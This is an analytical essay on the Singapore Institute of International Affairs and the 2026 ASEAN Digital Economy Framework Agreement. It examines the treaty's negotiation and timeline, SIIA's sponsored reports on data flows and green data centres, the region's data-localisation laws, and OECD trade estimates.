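# The Singapore Institute of International Affairs on the ASEAN Digital Economy

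## SIIA and the ASEAN digital agreement

The Singapore Institute of International Affairs (SIIA) is a non-profit think tank that works on policy in Southeast Asia. Since the early 2020s it has often addressed the differences in how the region's countries regulate data, online payments and electronic documents, which force a company that sells in several of them to satisfy each set of rules separately. On 14 November 2026, ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the region's intergovernmental body, signed a binding treaty on the subject in Manila, the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA). Governments negotiated the treaty, and only they can put it into law. SIIA works from outside government, with businesses, in the press and among other experts.

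### The institute

SIIA has had close ties to the state almost from the beginning. According to its *About Us*, a group of friends interested in international affairs founded the institute in 1962, three years before Singapore became a sovereign country. One of them, Tommy Koh, now an Ambassador-at-Large, wrote to Chatham House in London for advice on how to run it. SIIA's president at the time, G.G. Thomson, was a Scottish colonial official who directed a centre for teaching civil servants about politics. Cambodia recognised Singapore in 1965 and invited a goodwill delegation a few months later. The new foreign ministry was still getting established, so the government asked SIIA to organise the visit.

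Simon Tay is SIIA's chairman. The Singapore International Energy Week profile *Simon SC Tay* describes him as a public intellectual who also advises large corporations and policy-makers, and mentions that SIIA has advised the Indonesian and Myanmar governments on foreign investment.

SIIA calls itself independent. Its members elect a Council, which guides a professional staff together with advisers from business and academia. Its money comes from research grants, private donations, corporate sponsorship and membership fees. It also cites its rank as Asia's top independent think tank in a University of Pennsylvania index, though that index last appeared in 2020. This independence seems to concern who runs the institute. It does not mean that SIIA keeps its distance from companies or ministries, as a recent report on Singapore's competitiveness shows.

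For that report, *Tested Through Turmoil*, SIIA held a series of roundtables with representatives of multinational corporations. According to SIIA's *Singapore's Competitiveness Depends on Deepening Links with ASEAN*, it held them in association with the government's Economic Strategy Review and passed what it heard to one of the review's committees. The roundtables led to twelve recommendations, including help for businesses with rising costs. Two companies, Evonik and Equinix Singapore, supported the report, and Evonik's president for Asia Pacific praises Singapore's reliability in the press release. All of this is public and does not make the recommendations wrong, but the report is good evidence of what the invited companies want and much weaker evidence of how widespread a difficulty is, because nobody drew a sample and the firms that stayed away were not counted. The same caution applies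 to SIIA's 2022 and 2023 reports on the digital economy, which also rest on conversations with businesses and officials.

SIIA's commentaries, many of them in *The Business Times* and *The Straits Times*, are arguments for particular policies. Readers can test them by checking the reasoning and any outside figures they use.

SIIA is a founding member of ASEAN-ISIS, a network of Southeast Asian think tanks that dates from 1988. Through the network, it takes part in "Track II" diplomacy, which consists of unofficial policy talks among researchers, former officials, business people and civil society. Since 2024, SIIA has also coordinated the network's yearly ASEAN Think Tanks Summit. Such meetings produce joint recommendations, which reflect expert opinion and do not bind governments.

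### How ASEAN makes rules

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok on 8 August 1967. It now has eleven members; Timor-Leste, the newest, joined on 26 October 2025. ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus rather than by majority vote, so a proposal goes ahead when no government objects strongly enough to block it. ASEAN has no parliament that can pass laws for the whole region. To make a binding common rule, the governments must negotiate and sign a treaty, and each must then complete whatever approval its own law requires.

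In such a system a hesitant member has to be persuaded or accommodated, and the DEFA talks involved both. Satvinder Singh, ASEAN's deputy secretary-general for economic affairs, described the persuasion at a conference in 2026. In GovInsider's *ASEAN's digital economy framework to cement regional integration*, he recalls that less developed members at first thought the agreement would mainly benefit Singapore and Malaysia. The negotiating team responded with estimates that showed the largest relative gains per head going to the less developed members, including Indonesia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. Singh said resistance then receded and no country turned back. He had a stake in presenting this as a success, and the estimates came from the side that wanted agreement. Still, the episode fairly illustrates how consensus works, since the sceptical members had to see a gain for themselves before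 the talks could advance.

### Four terms

A digital economy agreement is a treaty that sets common or compatible rules for digital trade, data, payments and related matters. For example, Vietnam might agree to accept an electronic shipping document from a Thai exporter instead of a stamped paper original.

A cross-border data flow is the transfer of data from one country to another for storage, processing or use, as when a Singapore retailer stores its Indonesian customers' orders on a server in Singapore. Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside the country. A bank under such a rule might have to keep its customers' records on domestic servers even if its head office and computing staff are abroad.

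Interoperability is the ability of national rules or technical systems to work together without being identical. A Malaysian tourist who pays a Bangkok stallholder by scanning a code relies on it, because the two use different national payment systems.

In *Defa opens Asean opportunities for Singapore SMEs* (Yeo, 2026), Carmen Chan, a transaction banker at the Singapore bank OCBC, says that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) may not know what exchange rate they will get, when a supplier will receive a payment, or whether the full amount will arrive. ASEAN countries also differ in how far their laws recognise electronic trade documents, so some transactions still need paper, which makes them slower and more expensive.

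### From the e-commerce agreement to DEFA

DEFA will replace ASEAN's earlier treaty in this field, the Agreement on Electronic Commerce. *ASEAN Digital Integration*, a page from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI), says the agreement was signed in 2018, when Singapore chaired ASEAN, and entered into force in 2021. However, in November 2026 the ministry, now the Ministry of Energy, Trade and Industry (METI), dated the agreement to 2019, according to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026).

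In 2021, ASEAN set out plans for a larger agreement in its post-pandemic programme, the Bandar Seri Begawan Roadmap. The roadmap called for a study of a possible DEFA by 2023 and for negotiations to start by 2025. The Boston Consulting Group carried out the study. Yeo (2026) notes in *What is Asean's Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?* that ASEAN's members commissioned the study and their economic ministers endorsed it. ASEAN's leaders also adopted a set of principles for the talks.

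Ministers then opened negotiations on 3 September 2023, earlier than the roadmap required. At the launch, Gan Kim Yong, the Singapore minister who would sign the treaty three years later, said the agreement would "digitally join up our region" (MTI, *ASEAN launches negotiations on ASEAN DEFA and bolsters regional economic integration*, 2023).

Thailand led the negotiating committee through fourteen rounds. On 24 October 2025, in Kuala Lumpur, ministers announced the "substantial conclusion" of the talks (ASEAN, 2025). But in March 2026 a Philippine trade official, Marie Sherylyn Aquia, told BusinessWorld that delegates were still negotiating several articles. Aquia hoped the text would be "clean and legally scrubbed" by the middle of the year.

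The negotiations ended only after the economic ministers, meeting in Cebu on 7 May 2026, instructed their senior officials to settle all remaining issues. The officials did so in Manila between 27 and 29 May, and ASEAN (2026) announced the end of the negotiations the next day. The ministers signed the agreement on 14 November, on the sidelines of another of their council meetings. *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market* (Nuval, 2026) reports that President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines, that year's ASEAN chair, handed the signed agreement to ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, at the opening of the leaders' summit a day later.

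### What DEFA covers

The treaty is ASEAN's first separate, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. In its statement of May 2026, ASEAN listed these subjects:

- digital trade and cross-border e-commerce
- data governance and privacy
- digital identity
- electronic payments
- online safety and cooperation on cybersecurity
- competition policy
- emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence
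- the movement of digitally skilled workers between countries

Radar Digital's *ASEAN signs DEFA agreement for digital trade and payments* (2026) also mentions consumer protection and the protection of source code, the human-readable text of a computer program. Source code clauses in trade treaties usually limit a government's power to demand a foreign company's code as a condition of entering the market.

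ASEAN already has projects on several of these subjects. Customs authorities exchange trade documents electronically through the ASEAN Single Window, and the members have been linking their payment systems and working on a common identification number for businesses. DEFA brings this work under a treaty. The projects that Gan expects to come first are closely related to it: digital payments, digital identities that let businesses check whom they are trading with, and electronic trade documents.

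### Unequal readiness

ASEAN members differ widely in digital infrastructure, regulation and business skills. In AsiaOne's *ASEAN digital economy deal to boost payments, trade and business opportunities* (2026), Gan cites these differences to explain why a "very complex agreement" took several years to negotiate.

DEFA lets countries that are ready go ahead with an initiative while the others keep the right to join later. For example, Gan told Cepeda, countries prepared to let data cross their borders in certain sectors could start among themselves, subject to safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Gan said this means ASEAN need not move at the pace of its slowest member.

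The arrangement probably made agreement possible, but it can leave differences between countries in place. If four countries connect their systems in some field and seven wait, a company that trades across the region still faces several regimes, though fewer than before. The national exceptions that Radar Digital reports can have a similar effect, since a government can invoke privacy or security to keep a restriction that businesses want removed. Because signing DEFA does not determine which projects a country joins, how far the agreement reduces these differences will depend a good deal on how many countries opt into each project.

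Timor-Leste is the clearest case. It became a member two days after the ministers announced substantial conclusion, too late to shape most of the text. In October 2025, Vietnam's trade ministry warned in MOIT's *ASEAN expected to sign DEFA in 2026* (2025) that Timor-Leste might need more time to take part, and Singh later said it would join "when ready". Accounts of its position after the signing differ slightly. In a Thai-language report by the business newspaper Bangkokbiznews (2026), Thailand's deputy prime minister and commerce minister, Suphajee Suthumpun, says all eleven countries signed. Radar Digital reports that Timorese representatives took part in the ceremony but, citing METI, that the country's formal accession still awaits the necessary procedures. Both accounts can be true if Timor-Leste has signed but not yet become a party.

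### When it takes effect

Singapore has given the most exact date. METI says that DEFA will enter into force 180 days after signature, and *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* (Ranosa-Joshi, 2026) reports the same interval. If counted from 14 November 2026, the interval ends on 13 May 2027. ASEAN gives the looser date of early 2027, and *ASEAN Signs Digital Pact as Wong Urges Payment and Energy Links* (EconoTimes, 2026) also notes this difference. The difference is probably one of wording, since Gan also spoke of early 2027 on the day METI published the 180-day figure.

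Suphajee also names May 2027, but as a target that depends on each country completing its domestic procedures. Aquia had said in March that the Philippines would have to ratify the treaty, which means approving it formally under its own law. It is unclear from press reports of the Singaporean and Thai statements how many countries must finish before DEFA binds anyone, or what happens to a member that is late.

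There are reasons to expect a delay. The e-commerce agreement did not enter into force until 2021, at least two years after it was signed, whichever of the two reported signing dates is correct. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, predicted a gap of 12 to 18 months for DEFA in *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025). Counted from the actual signing, that would mean entry into force between November 2027 and May 2028. But JETRO wrote before the text was final, and Daily Guardian's *ASEAN completes landmark digital economy deal talks* later reported that members would begin their domestic legal work as soon as negotiations ended, months before the signing. May 2027 is therefore possible, but it is safer to treat it as the governments' plan than as a fixed date.

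Even if the plan holds, businesses will probably see little immediate change, because officials and companies have to connect payment, identity and document systems project by project. Gan hopes to have a few such projects ready when the agreement enters into force. Singapore, which takes over the ASEAN chair in 2027, also intends to work with the other governments on practical guides for firms, because many of the smaller ones lack the staff to work out what the agreement offers them.

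## What businesses and officials told SIIA: the 2022 and 2023 reports

SIIA published both of its long reports on the digital economy before ministers opened the DEFA negotiations in September 2023. *Charting ASEAN's Digital Future* (2022) surveys the obstacles to digital growth in the region. Jessica Wau and Janessa Kong, two of the institute's staff, wrote *Building a Digital-Green ASEAN* (2023), which is mainly about how digital growth and climate policy affect each other. In its foreword, Simon Tay admits that SIIA is not "specialized in technology or the digital economy". The institute looked at the subject more closely during the pandemic, when it served as the think tank for a task force on Singapore's recovery. It relied heavily on what other people told it for both reports.

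### Who took part

For the first report, SIIA held roundtables and interviews between November 2021 and April 2022, mostly to hear from the private sector. For the second, it held closed-door roundtables and interviews with officials as well as companies between September 2022 and April 2023. (SIIA's press release, *Creating a "Digital-Green" Ecosystem is Critical for ASEAN* (2023), lists the starting date as September 2021, but the report lists September 2022.) Researchers also travelled to Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam. They organised the work around four themes: innovation, inclusion, interoperability and sustainability.

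An appendix to the 2023 report lists more than sixty participating organisations, including ministries, research institutes, and companies such as Alibaba, DHL, Gojek, Meta and Visa. All the Southeast Asian ministries and agencies on the list are from Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Vietnam. Wau and Kong started with these four countries because Singapore has a relatively advanced digital economy and the other three are manufacturing hubs whose governments want to develop theirs. This was a reasonable starting point, but the report consequently contains little about Cambodia, Laos or Myanmar, whose governments would later need persuading that DEFA was worthwhile.

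Small firms are also hard to find on the list, except through bodies like the Thai Startup Trade Association and the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry. Yet Wau and Kong name three barriers that keep small firms from going digital: they lack digital skills, see the cost as unnecessary, and have nobody to guide them. This may all be true, but it probably reflects in large part what officials, associations and bigger companies believe about small firms.

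Wau and Kong do not explain how SIIA chose the participants or whether any declined. They also do not distinguish the organisations that attended a roundtable from those that gave an interview or met the researchers abroad. SIIA did not explain its selection on the web page or in the press release for the 2022 report either.

Private interviews are a good way to learn what a problem consists of. A company's lawyer can point to the clause in a decree that stops a transfer of data, and may speak more frankly in private than on the record. But like the roundtables on Singapore's competitiveness, these interviews cannot show how common a problem is or what it costs. Ten companies might complain about the same rule only because the organisers happened to invite ten cloud providers. A survey at least counts the answers. In the Singapore FinTech Association's *Data Without Borders* (2025), for example,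 a majority of respondents thought that a regional framework such as a robust DEFA would be transformative. SIIA's reports contain no comparable tally of what participants said.

### The obstacles

The Tech for Good Institute's *The Emerging Policy Challenges to ASEAN's Digital Future* summarises four obstacles from the 2022 report. The first is that gaps in trade and investment rules and poor coordination between regulators on data make the region less attractive as a market. Another is uneven infrastructure. Rural areas have worse connections than cities and may fall further behind as more of the economy moves online.

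SIIA also warned that digital systems could splinter into incompatible ones. The risk comes partly from the rivalry between the United States and China, which has led to supply chain restrictions and a race to write digital trade rules. ASEAN countries might then have to pay for duplicate or incompatible technology with money better spent on infrastructure. At the launch, SIIA (2022) quoted Wau as saying that ASEAN "does not want to be forced to choose between sides".

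The last obstacle is the environmental cost of digital growth, along with the risk that growth will widen inequality.

In response, SIIA proposed three areas for cooperation. It said governments should build digital skills, especially in small firms; make their rules and standards interoperable, above all for cross-border data flows; and work together on the social and environmental effects of digitalisation. The third area included greener data centres and a discussion of regional net-zero goals, which are targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions until removals balance any that remain.

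These are broad aims, and few governments would object to them. The disagreement is over data, and here the 2023 report is more useful because the researchers had also asked why governments restrict its movement. From their trips they drew up a list of four concerns:

- privacy, together with cyberattacks, scams and misinformation
- national security and foreign interference in domestic affairs
- loss of control over data once it has left the country
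- harm to the domestic economy, including unfair competition between multinationals and small local firms

Wau and Kong take these concerns seriously but conclude that localisation costs more than it brings in, since open data flows attract foreign investment. They attribute part of the resistance to the difficulty of valuing data flows. They do not estimate that value themselves, so a finance ministry that doubted the benefits would still have no figure to weigh against its worries.

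ASEAN already had two tools for companies that move data: a Data Management Framework and a set of Model Contractual Clauses. The clauses are ready-made terms for contracts that involve personal data. Both tools are voluntary, so their use is hard to track. Wau and Kong think it "appears to be low at best", but they have no count to support this.

Paper documents are a more measurable obstacle. Wau and Kong cite the International Chamber of Commerce, which found that an average cross-border transaction requires 36 documents and 240 copies, and that companies have digitised less than 1% of trade documents. But ASEAN countries exchanged more than a million electronic certificates of origin through the ASEAN Single Window in 2022, reportedly saving $150 million. That is at most about $150 per certificate, which is modest for a large exporter but could matter to a small one that ships often.

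### Four countries

Indonesia has about 270 million people, and its policymakers estimate that it will need nine million digitally skilled workers by 2030. It loosened its data rules in 2019, allowing private companies to keep most data abroad, but banks, insurers and other financial businesses still face a localisation requirement. The government is building four national data centres for its own records.

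Vietnam's government wants the digital economy to contribute 30% of GDP by 2030, and in 2022 it drafted a more detailed law on electronic transactions. But a series of decrees also requires digital service providers to keep data in Vietnam and open an office there. Wau and Kong write that these requirements worry businesses, but they don't name the businesses or estimate the cost of compliance.

Thailand brought its data protection law fully into effect in 2022, and its government regularly works with large companies on training and innovation. But companies complained about planning and doubted whether the government could finish some of its large regional development projects on schedule. Wau and Kong recommend regular channels of consultation, since existing cooperation is arranged project by project.

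The report presents Singapore chiefly as a model for other ASEAN countries. Singapore signed its first digital economy agreement with New Zealand and Chile in 2020, then others with Australia, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and it has memorandums on digital and green cooperation with four ASEAN neighbours. Wau and Kong write that Singapore hopes these agreements will supply norms for the region. This is also the Singapore government's policy, and one of its agencies was among the report's sponsors.

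Most of the figures and legal details in these country profiles come from government plans, law firms and the press, which the footnotes cite. The interviews mainly supply businesses' reactions. The profiles are therefore uneven as evidence, because readers can look up Indonesia's 2019 regulation but cannot check how strongly Thai companies felt about their government's timetable.

### Digital growth and carbon

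SIIA's most distinctive idea in these reports is that governments should plan digital growth and cuts in carbon emissions together. "Going digital must also mean going green," Tay said in SIIA's 2022 press release. Wau and Kong observe that national digital plans in the region had no green chapter and did not explain how digital tools could help meet climate goals.

Data centres, the buildings full of servers that run online services, use a lot of electricity. But digital tools can also save energy, for instance by finding shorter routes for ships or helping manufacturers track their suppliers' emissions. Wau and Kong want cleaner power and more efficient technology, and they reject slowing digitalisation to save energy.

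SIIA supports its recommendation on greener data centres with evidence of their electricity use and growth. Data centres use nearly 1% of the world's electricity, by what SIIA calls conservative estimates, and the consultancy Kearney expected Southeast Asia's market for rented data-centre space to grow by 16.5% a year, to $6.5 billion in 2026. Singapore had 60% of the region's capacity. The chapter's best argument for a regional approach is that investment shifted towards Indonesia and Malaysia after Singapore's government stopped approving new centres in 2019, so a national limit on building moved some of the growth to neighbouring countries.

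One remedy is to waste less power. Engineers measure waste by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power a data centre consumes divided by the power that goes to its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.30, a centre uses 0.30 units of power on cooling, backup systems and the like for every unit it uses on computing. When Singapore allowed new data centres again, it ran a pilot scheme that accepted only designs with a PUE below 1.30. The other remedy is renewable energy, which companies find hard to obtain because certificates are expensive, purchase contracts are inflexible, and ASEAN has no established market for good carbon credits.

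Wau and Kong then describe what companies have done to cut waste and use cleaner power. Microsoft and Google had pledged to match their electricity use hour by hour with renewable power by 2030. Equinix, which rents out space in data centres, had installed 43.5 megawatts of fuel cells in the United States and a new cooling system in Singapore. Huawei uses AI to manage power and cooling. These examples show that the technology exists, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would achieve in ASEAN. Several are from outside the region, and the footnotes mostly cite the companies' own web pages, including an Equinix advertorial.

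One of the examples is also wrong. Wau and Kong write that AI software from Google and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reduced the electricity consumed in a Google data centre by 40%. According to the title of the DeepMind post they cite, the software cut the *cooling* bill by 40%. In a centre with a PUE of 1.30, everything except the computing equipment uses about 23% of the power, so a 40% cut in cooling power would save at most about 9% of the total.

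Wau and Kong propose that governments encourage renewable energy and trade it across borders, set interoperable PUE standards, and promote green certification for buildings. The evidence supports this in a general way, since efficient designs are available and Singapore has already required them. But Wau and Kong do not estimate how much energy a common standard would save or what it would cost. PUE is also a ratio, so a very efficient data centre can run on coal, and a region can improve its average PUE while its total consumption rises. The standard would therefore do little for the climate without renewable power, which is much harder to arrange.

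SIIA also links data localisation to carbon emissions, arguing that companies would need fewer data centres and less energy if they did not have to store data in every country where they operate. This is plausible where localisation forces a company to run half-empty servers in several places. But the energy needed depends mostly on how much computing customers want, and the emissions depend on where the power comes from. Moving data from a country with clean electricity to one that burns more gas or coal could raise emissions. Without figures, the environmental case for open data flows is a hypothesis, so the argument for them has to rest mainly on their economic benefits.

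### What SIIA wanted from DEFA

The 2023 report ends with ten recommendations. Two are for companies, which should digitise their supply chains and make data centres greener. Three are for digital policymakers, who should allow data to cross borders with safeguards, harmonise standards through digital and green economy agreements, and bring the "digital-green" agenda into existing ASEAN bodies. The remaining five are about the wider economy and include linked carbon markets, a regional grid for renewable power, better training, and "sandboxes" in which companies can test new products under relaxed rules.

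DEFA comes up in several of these. Wau and Kong suggest that DEFA include principles on data flows and that ASEAN members join the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, an international system that certifies companies' handling of personal data. They advise the negotiators to set clear standards and borrow from existing digital economy agreements. Their most original suggestion is a green chapter, either in DEFA itself or in a later agreement.

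ASEAN's list of what DEFA covers includes several subjects that SIIA had discussed, such as data governance and digital skills, but not the environment. The overlap is poor evidence of SIIA's influence because, as Wau and Kong themselves report, Indonesia had already named payments, identification, data protection and skills as issues for DEFA as ASEAN's chair in 2023. The green chapter would have been a better test of SIIA's influence, but ASEAN does not seem to have taken it up so far.

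### The sponsors

Huawei was the main sponsor of the 2022 report, with support from Amazon Web Services, Google, the software company SAP and the Hinrich Foundation, which promotes international trade. The 2023 report's sponsors were Equinix, Huawei, Microsoft, Tata Consultancy Services and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industry.

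All of them have a stake in the subject. Amazon, Google, Huawei and Microsoft sell cloud computing, and localisation rules can force them to build or rent servers in countries they would rather serve from elsewhere. SAP and Tata Consultancy Services sell software and services to companies that operate in many countries, so they also gain from compatible rules. Equinix's position is less clear, because localisation can also create customers for local data centres. IMDA helped run the data-centre pilot that Wau and Kong describe and co-organised the conferences where SIIA launched both reports.

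Such interests do not show that anyone distorted the findings. Huawei, which has faced American trade restrictions since 2019, would obviously welcome a warning against splitting technology along political lines. But two large American companies paid for the same report, and ASEAN governments had their own reasons not to take sides. All four companies in the data-centre examples sponsored at least one of the reports, but they are also among the best-known companies in the business, and an author with no sponsors might well have picked them.

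SIIA repeats its claim to independence in both press releases and names its sponsors. A disclaimer in the 2023 report states that the views are the authors' own unless credited to someone else, and do not necessarily reflect those of the sponsors and other contributors. The Hinrich Foundation's *Charting ASEAN's digital future* (2022) likewise makes the authors solely responsible for the first report, which the foundation "partially supported". These statements establish who is responsible for the text, but not whether sponsors could propose participants, suggest topics or comment on drafts.

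Eight of the nine organisations that sponsored one or both reports are also listed as participants for 2023; the exception is Tata Consultancy Services. Because the interviews were private and the reports rarely attribute points to particular participants, readers cannot separate the sponsors' views from everyone else's. The Tech for Good Institute agreed with the 2022 findings, but this adds little independent support, since the institute describes SIIA as a partner and is listed as a participant for 2023.

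## The argument for compatible data rules, and what measurements show

Simon Tay and Jessica Wau set out SIIA's case for common digital rules in a policy brief published by the European University Institute in Florence. They start from the point that growing online commerce needs new trade rules. Singapore has responded with digital economy agreements, which, according to SIIA's summary of the brief, make the partners' standards and systems interoperable. Singapore and like-minded countries hope to build these agreements into wider networks.

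A 2026 review by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) confirms that the region is moving this way. One of the review's chapters, *Deepening and broadening digital trade integration from DEFA to the WTO*, reports that 44% of ASEAN countries' regional trade agreements have a digital trade chapter, compared with 27% worldwide.

Tay and Wau also argue that the rivalry between the United States and China, especially over technology, makes digital cooperation more uncertain. They think the effect is especially strong in ASEAN because both powers compete for influence there. For example, two ASEAN countries could adopt identical data laws and still struggle to connect their systems if one relied on Chinese equipment that American restrictions kept the other from using.

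The brief also considers how countries might handle this pressure, though SIIA's most concrete advice is in the 2023 report's recommendations for DEFA. An agreement among ASEAN members can bring their laws closer together, but it gives them little control over what Washington and Beijing ask of each country. In a joint statement with the United States in July 2025, Indonesia committed to recognising the US as providing adequate protection for personal data, which would make transfers there easier. The same statement set the American tariff on Indonesian goods at 19%, below the rate Washington had threatened. China has taken a gentler approach. CNA's *Singapore-China ties* (2026) describes a draft guide to contracts and data protection laws for firms that move data between ASEAN and China, which ASEAN's digital ministers have yet to endorse.

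### One firm and three data laws

Suppose a Singapore company with ten employees sells booking software to hair salons in Jakarta and Ho Chi Minh City. The salons enter their customers' names, phone numbers and appointments, which the company stores on a server in Singapore. Another chapter of the review, OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation*, describes the laws such a company would have faced in December 2025.

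Singapore's law is the easiest to follow. To pass the data to a support contractor in Manila, the company needs a contract or another legally enforceable obligation that protects the data to Singapore's standard.

Indonesia's law allows personal data to be sent to a country with adequate protection, or elsewhere under binding safeguards. But the government had not yet issued the regulations defining either term, and the authority meant to oversee transfers did not exist. The company therefore could not find out whether Singapore counted as adequate or what its contract with the Jakarta salon should contain. Indonesia had promised recognition to the United States before it published the criteria.

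In Vietnam, a 2023 decree requires firms to assess the impact of transferring data abroad. Officials can inspect the assessment, and a ministry can stop a transfer it considers harmful to national interests or security. Since July 2025, a separate law has required prior approval for transfers of "core" data. Haircut appointments are very unlikely to be core data, but the law defines its categories broadly, so a firm without a lawyer would still have to check. Another law on personal data took effect in January 2026.

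ASEAN's Model Contractual Clauses would save the company some of this work by giving it ready-made terms for its contract with each salon. Malaysia and Thailand accept the clauses as a safeguard, so they would be most useful if the company expanded to Kuala Lumpur or Bangkok. In Indonesia they might serve as the binding safeguard, though the company could not be sure until the regulations came out. In Vietnam they would not replace the impact assessment or limit the ministry's power to stop a transfer. A contract between a software company and a salon also cannot override a law that requires local storage.

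Under the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules, launched in June 2025, an assessor by contrast certifies the company's own privacy practices, which then become legally enforceable. Singapore and the Philippines take part, so certification could reassure the company about a contractor in Manila, or its clients about the company itself. The company would still need to work out what Indonesian and Vietnamese law requires. With only ten people, it might also spend more on getting certified than certification brings in.

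Both tools depend on governments accepting them, which is a good argument for Tay and Wau's position. The company's main difficulties are missing regulations in one country and official discretion in another, and it cannot fix either by contract.

### How much localisation there is

The OECD found that the number of laws and regulations explicitly requiring local data storage rose from two in 2012 to twelve in 2023. Ten of the twelve are of the strictest kind, which requires companies to store and process data locally and either bans transfers abroad or allows them only case by case. The Philippines and Thailand have drafted two more.

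Most of the growth is in Indonesia, which has five of the twelve measures, and Vietnam, which has four. Cambodia, Laos and Singapore have one each. (The chapter's text says seven countries have a measure in place, but this includes the two with only drafts.) Singapore's measure, in its Companies Act, is of the mildest kind, requiring businesses to store certain records locally but allowing them to keep the records abroad as well.

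This count of legal instruments is much better evidence than SIIA's interviews, but it does not show how much trade the instruments affect. A rule on internet domain names counts as much as one on all bank data. The count also misses some loosening of the rules. Indonesia's 2019 regulation replaced a stricter one from 2012, but it still counts as one measure because it restricts public-sector data. The trend towards localisation is real, though the rise from two to twelve probably makes it look more uniform than it is.

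Besides localisation, the booking company faces different approaches to regulating data transfers abroad. Indonesia, Vietnam and Brunei tend to decide on transfers case by case. Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand rely on clearer safeguards set out in advance, and Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have little regulation of transfers. Companies can therefore be unsure whether they may send data abroad even from a country that does not require local storage.

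### The case for restrictions

The concerns that SIIA's researchers listed in 2023 have practical grounds. Once data leaves the country, a privacy regulator may be unable to inspect the server that holds it or punish a company that misuses it. Police and financial supervisors worry that a foreign government could block their access to records or obtain the records itself. Some governments also want local data centres and technology companies to grow before they compete with Amazon or Alibaba on equal terms.

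Treaties also raise a democratic objection because they bind later governments, which may want to regulate technologies that the negotiators did not foresee. A treaty's safeguards are hard to assess before its text is public. In September 2026, civil society groups urged ASEAN to release DEFA's text and strengthen its safeguards for privacy, workers and regulatory autonomy, according to *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* (Liang, 2026). The day after the signing, Daily Tribune's *DEFA* page carried a similar complaint from labour groups, who also called for public consultations.

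The OECD accepts most of the aims of data localisation but recommends that governments regulate access and security instead of location. A central bank, for instance, could require banks to produce any record within a day, wherever they store it, and fine those that fail. The OECD also warns that localisation can make data less secure. A company barred from keeping a backup abroad could lose all its data in one flood.

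This reply works well when a supervisor needs records from a bank, because the bank could lose its local licence if it refused. It is weaker when the company has no local presence, because the regulator then needs help from another government, and Indonesia did not have its own data authority in place. It also doesn't answer the industrial argument. If the aim is to create customers for domestic data centres, guaranteed access to servers in Singapore doesn't achieve it. The industrial argument then depends on whether the domestic industry gains more than all other businesses lose through higher costs.

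Existing studies generally favour open data flows, but less decisively than supporters tend to imply. In joint modelling by the OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO), global exports would rise by 3.6% and GDP by 1.8% if all countries allowed data to flow with safeguards. The same work associates having no rules at all with losses, because foreign firms hesitate to send data to a country that does not protect it. One of the main studies of productivity also found more robust evidence of harm from restrictions on using data at home than from restrictions on sending it abroad. The evidence favours compatible safeguards over either tight restrictions or no rules, which is close to what SIIA recommends.

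### The estimate that DEFA could raise trade by 13 to 20 per cent

The OECD has produced the most careful estimate available for DEFA itself. It uses an index of digital trade commitments that covers 193 countries and 28 issues, from electronic signatures to taxation. Each issue scores 0 for no commitment, 0.5 for a non-binding one and 1 for a binding one, and some issues count more than others.

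The economists first calculated how much DEFA would raise the score for each pair of ASEAN countries. They then estimated how much more trade is associated with a higher score, using a gravity model, a standard statistical method that explains trade between two countries by factors such as their size and the costs of trading. They multiplied the two results to estimate how much trade would grow. In a hypothetical example, if each extra point were associated with 0.5% more trade, a pair that gained ten points would trade about 5% more.

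DEFA's text was not public at the time, so the researchers assumed three versions of it. They based the shallow version on the CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact that includes four ASEAN members, and the deep version on Singapore's digital economy agreement with the United Kingdom.

| Assumed version of DEFA | Commitments | Share of the maximum weighted score | Rise in trade within ASEAN | Rise in total trade |
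|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | As in the CPTPP | 54% | 13% | 2.8% |
| Deep | As in the UK–Singapore agreement | 70% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Extensive | Binding on all 28 issues | 100% | 20% | 4.2% |

The rise in total trade is much smaller because ASEAN countries trade mostly with countries outside ASEAN. The 20% figure is close to a theoretical limit, since the OECD says no country is likely to manage the extensive version at present.

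All three versions include binding commitments on data flows and on the location of computing facilities. These two issues carry a fifth of the total weight and account for more than a third of the shallow version's score. The range from 13% to 20% therefore reflects differences on other subjects, such as electronic invoicing and digital identity, and does not measure how much trade depends on data rules. If DEFA's data commitments turn out to be weak, even 13% may be too high.

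The OECD also cautions that the method leaves out the indirect effects of trade shifting between partners, so the results are probably upper bounds, although productivity gains could make the true effects larger. The economists also assume that every government carries out every commitment, which is doubtful in a treaty that lets members join projects at different times.

The estimates for individual countries broadly support what ASEAN's negotiators told hesitant members. Under the deep version, total exports would rise by 5.8% in Laos, 4.5% in Myanmar and 3.8% in Cambodia. These countries have the most to gain because they have the fewest commitments now, but they would also find the commitments hardest to implement. The chapter's opening summary lists Vietnam among the countries with the largest proportional gains, but its detailed analysis puts Vietnam among those with the smallest, because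 it sells relatively little to its neighbours and much of what it sells them is manufactured goods, which digital rules affect less.

### The US$2 trillion projection

Politicians and journalists more often cite a larger number from the Boston Consulting Group's study for ASEAN, US$2 trillion, as the possible size of ASEAN's digital economy in 2030. In the expanded public summary, ASEAN (2024) projects that the digital economy would triple to more than US$1 trillion by 2030 on its current path. A successful DEFA is supposed to double that.

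The consultants asked far more people than SIIA did, surveying over 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in all ten countries that were then ASEAN members, as well as more than 60 large companies. Such a survey can show which rules firms find difficult, but not how a treaty not yet negotiated would affect their sales. The extra trillion therefore depends on the consultants' assumptions about how firms would respond and how fully governments would implement the agreement.

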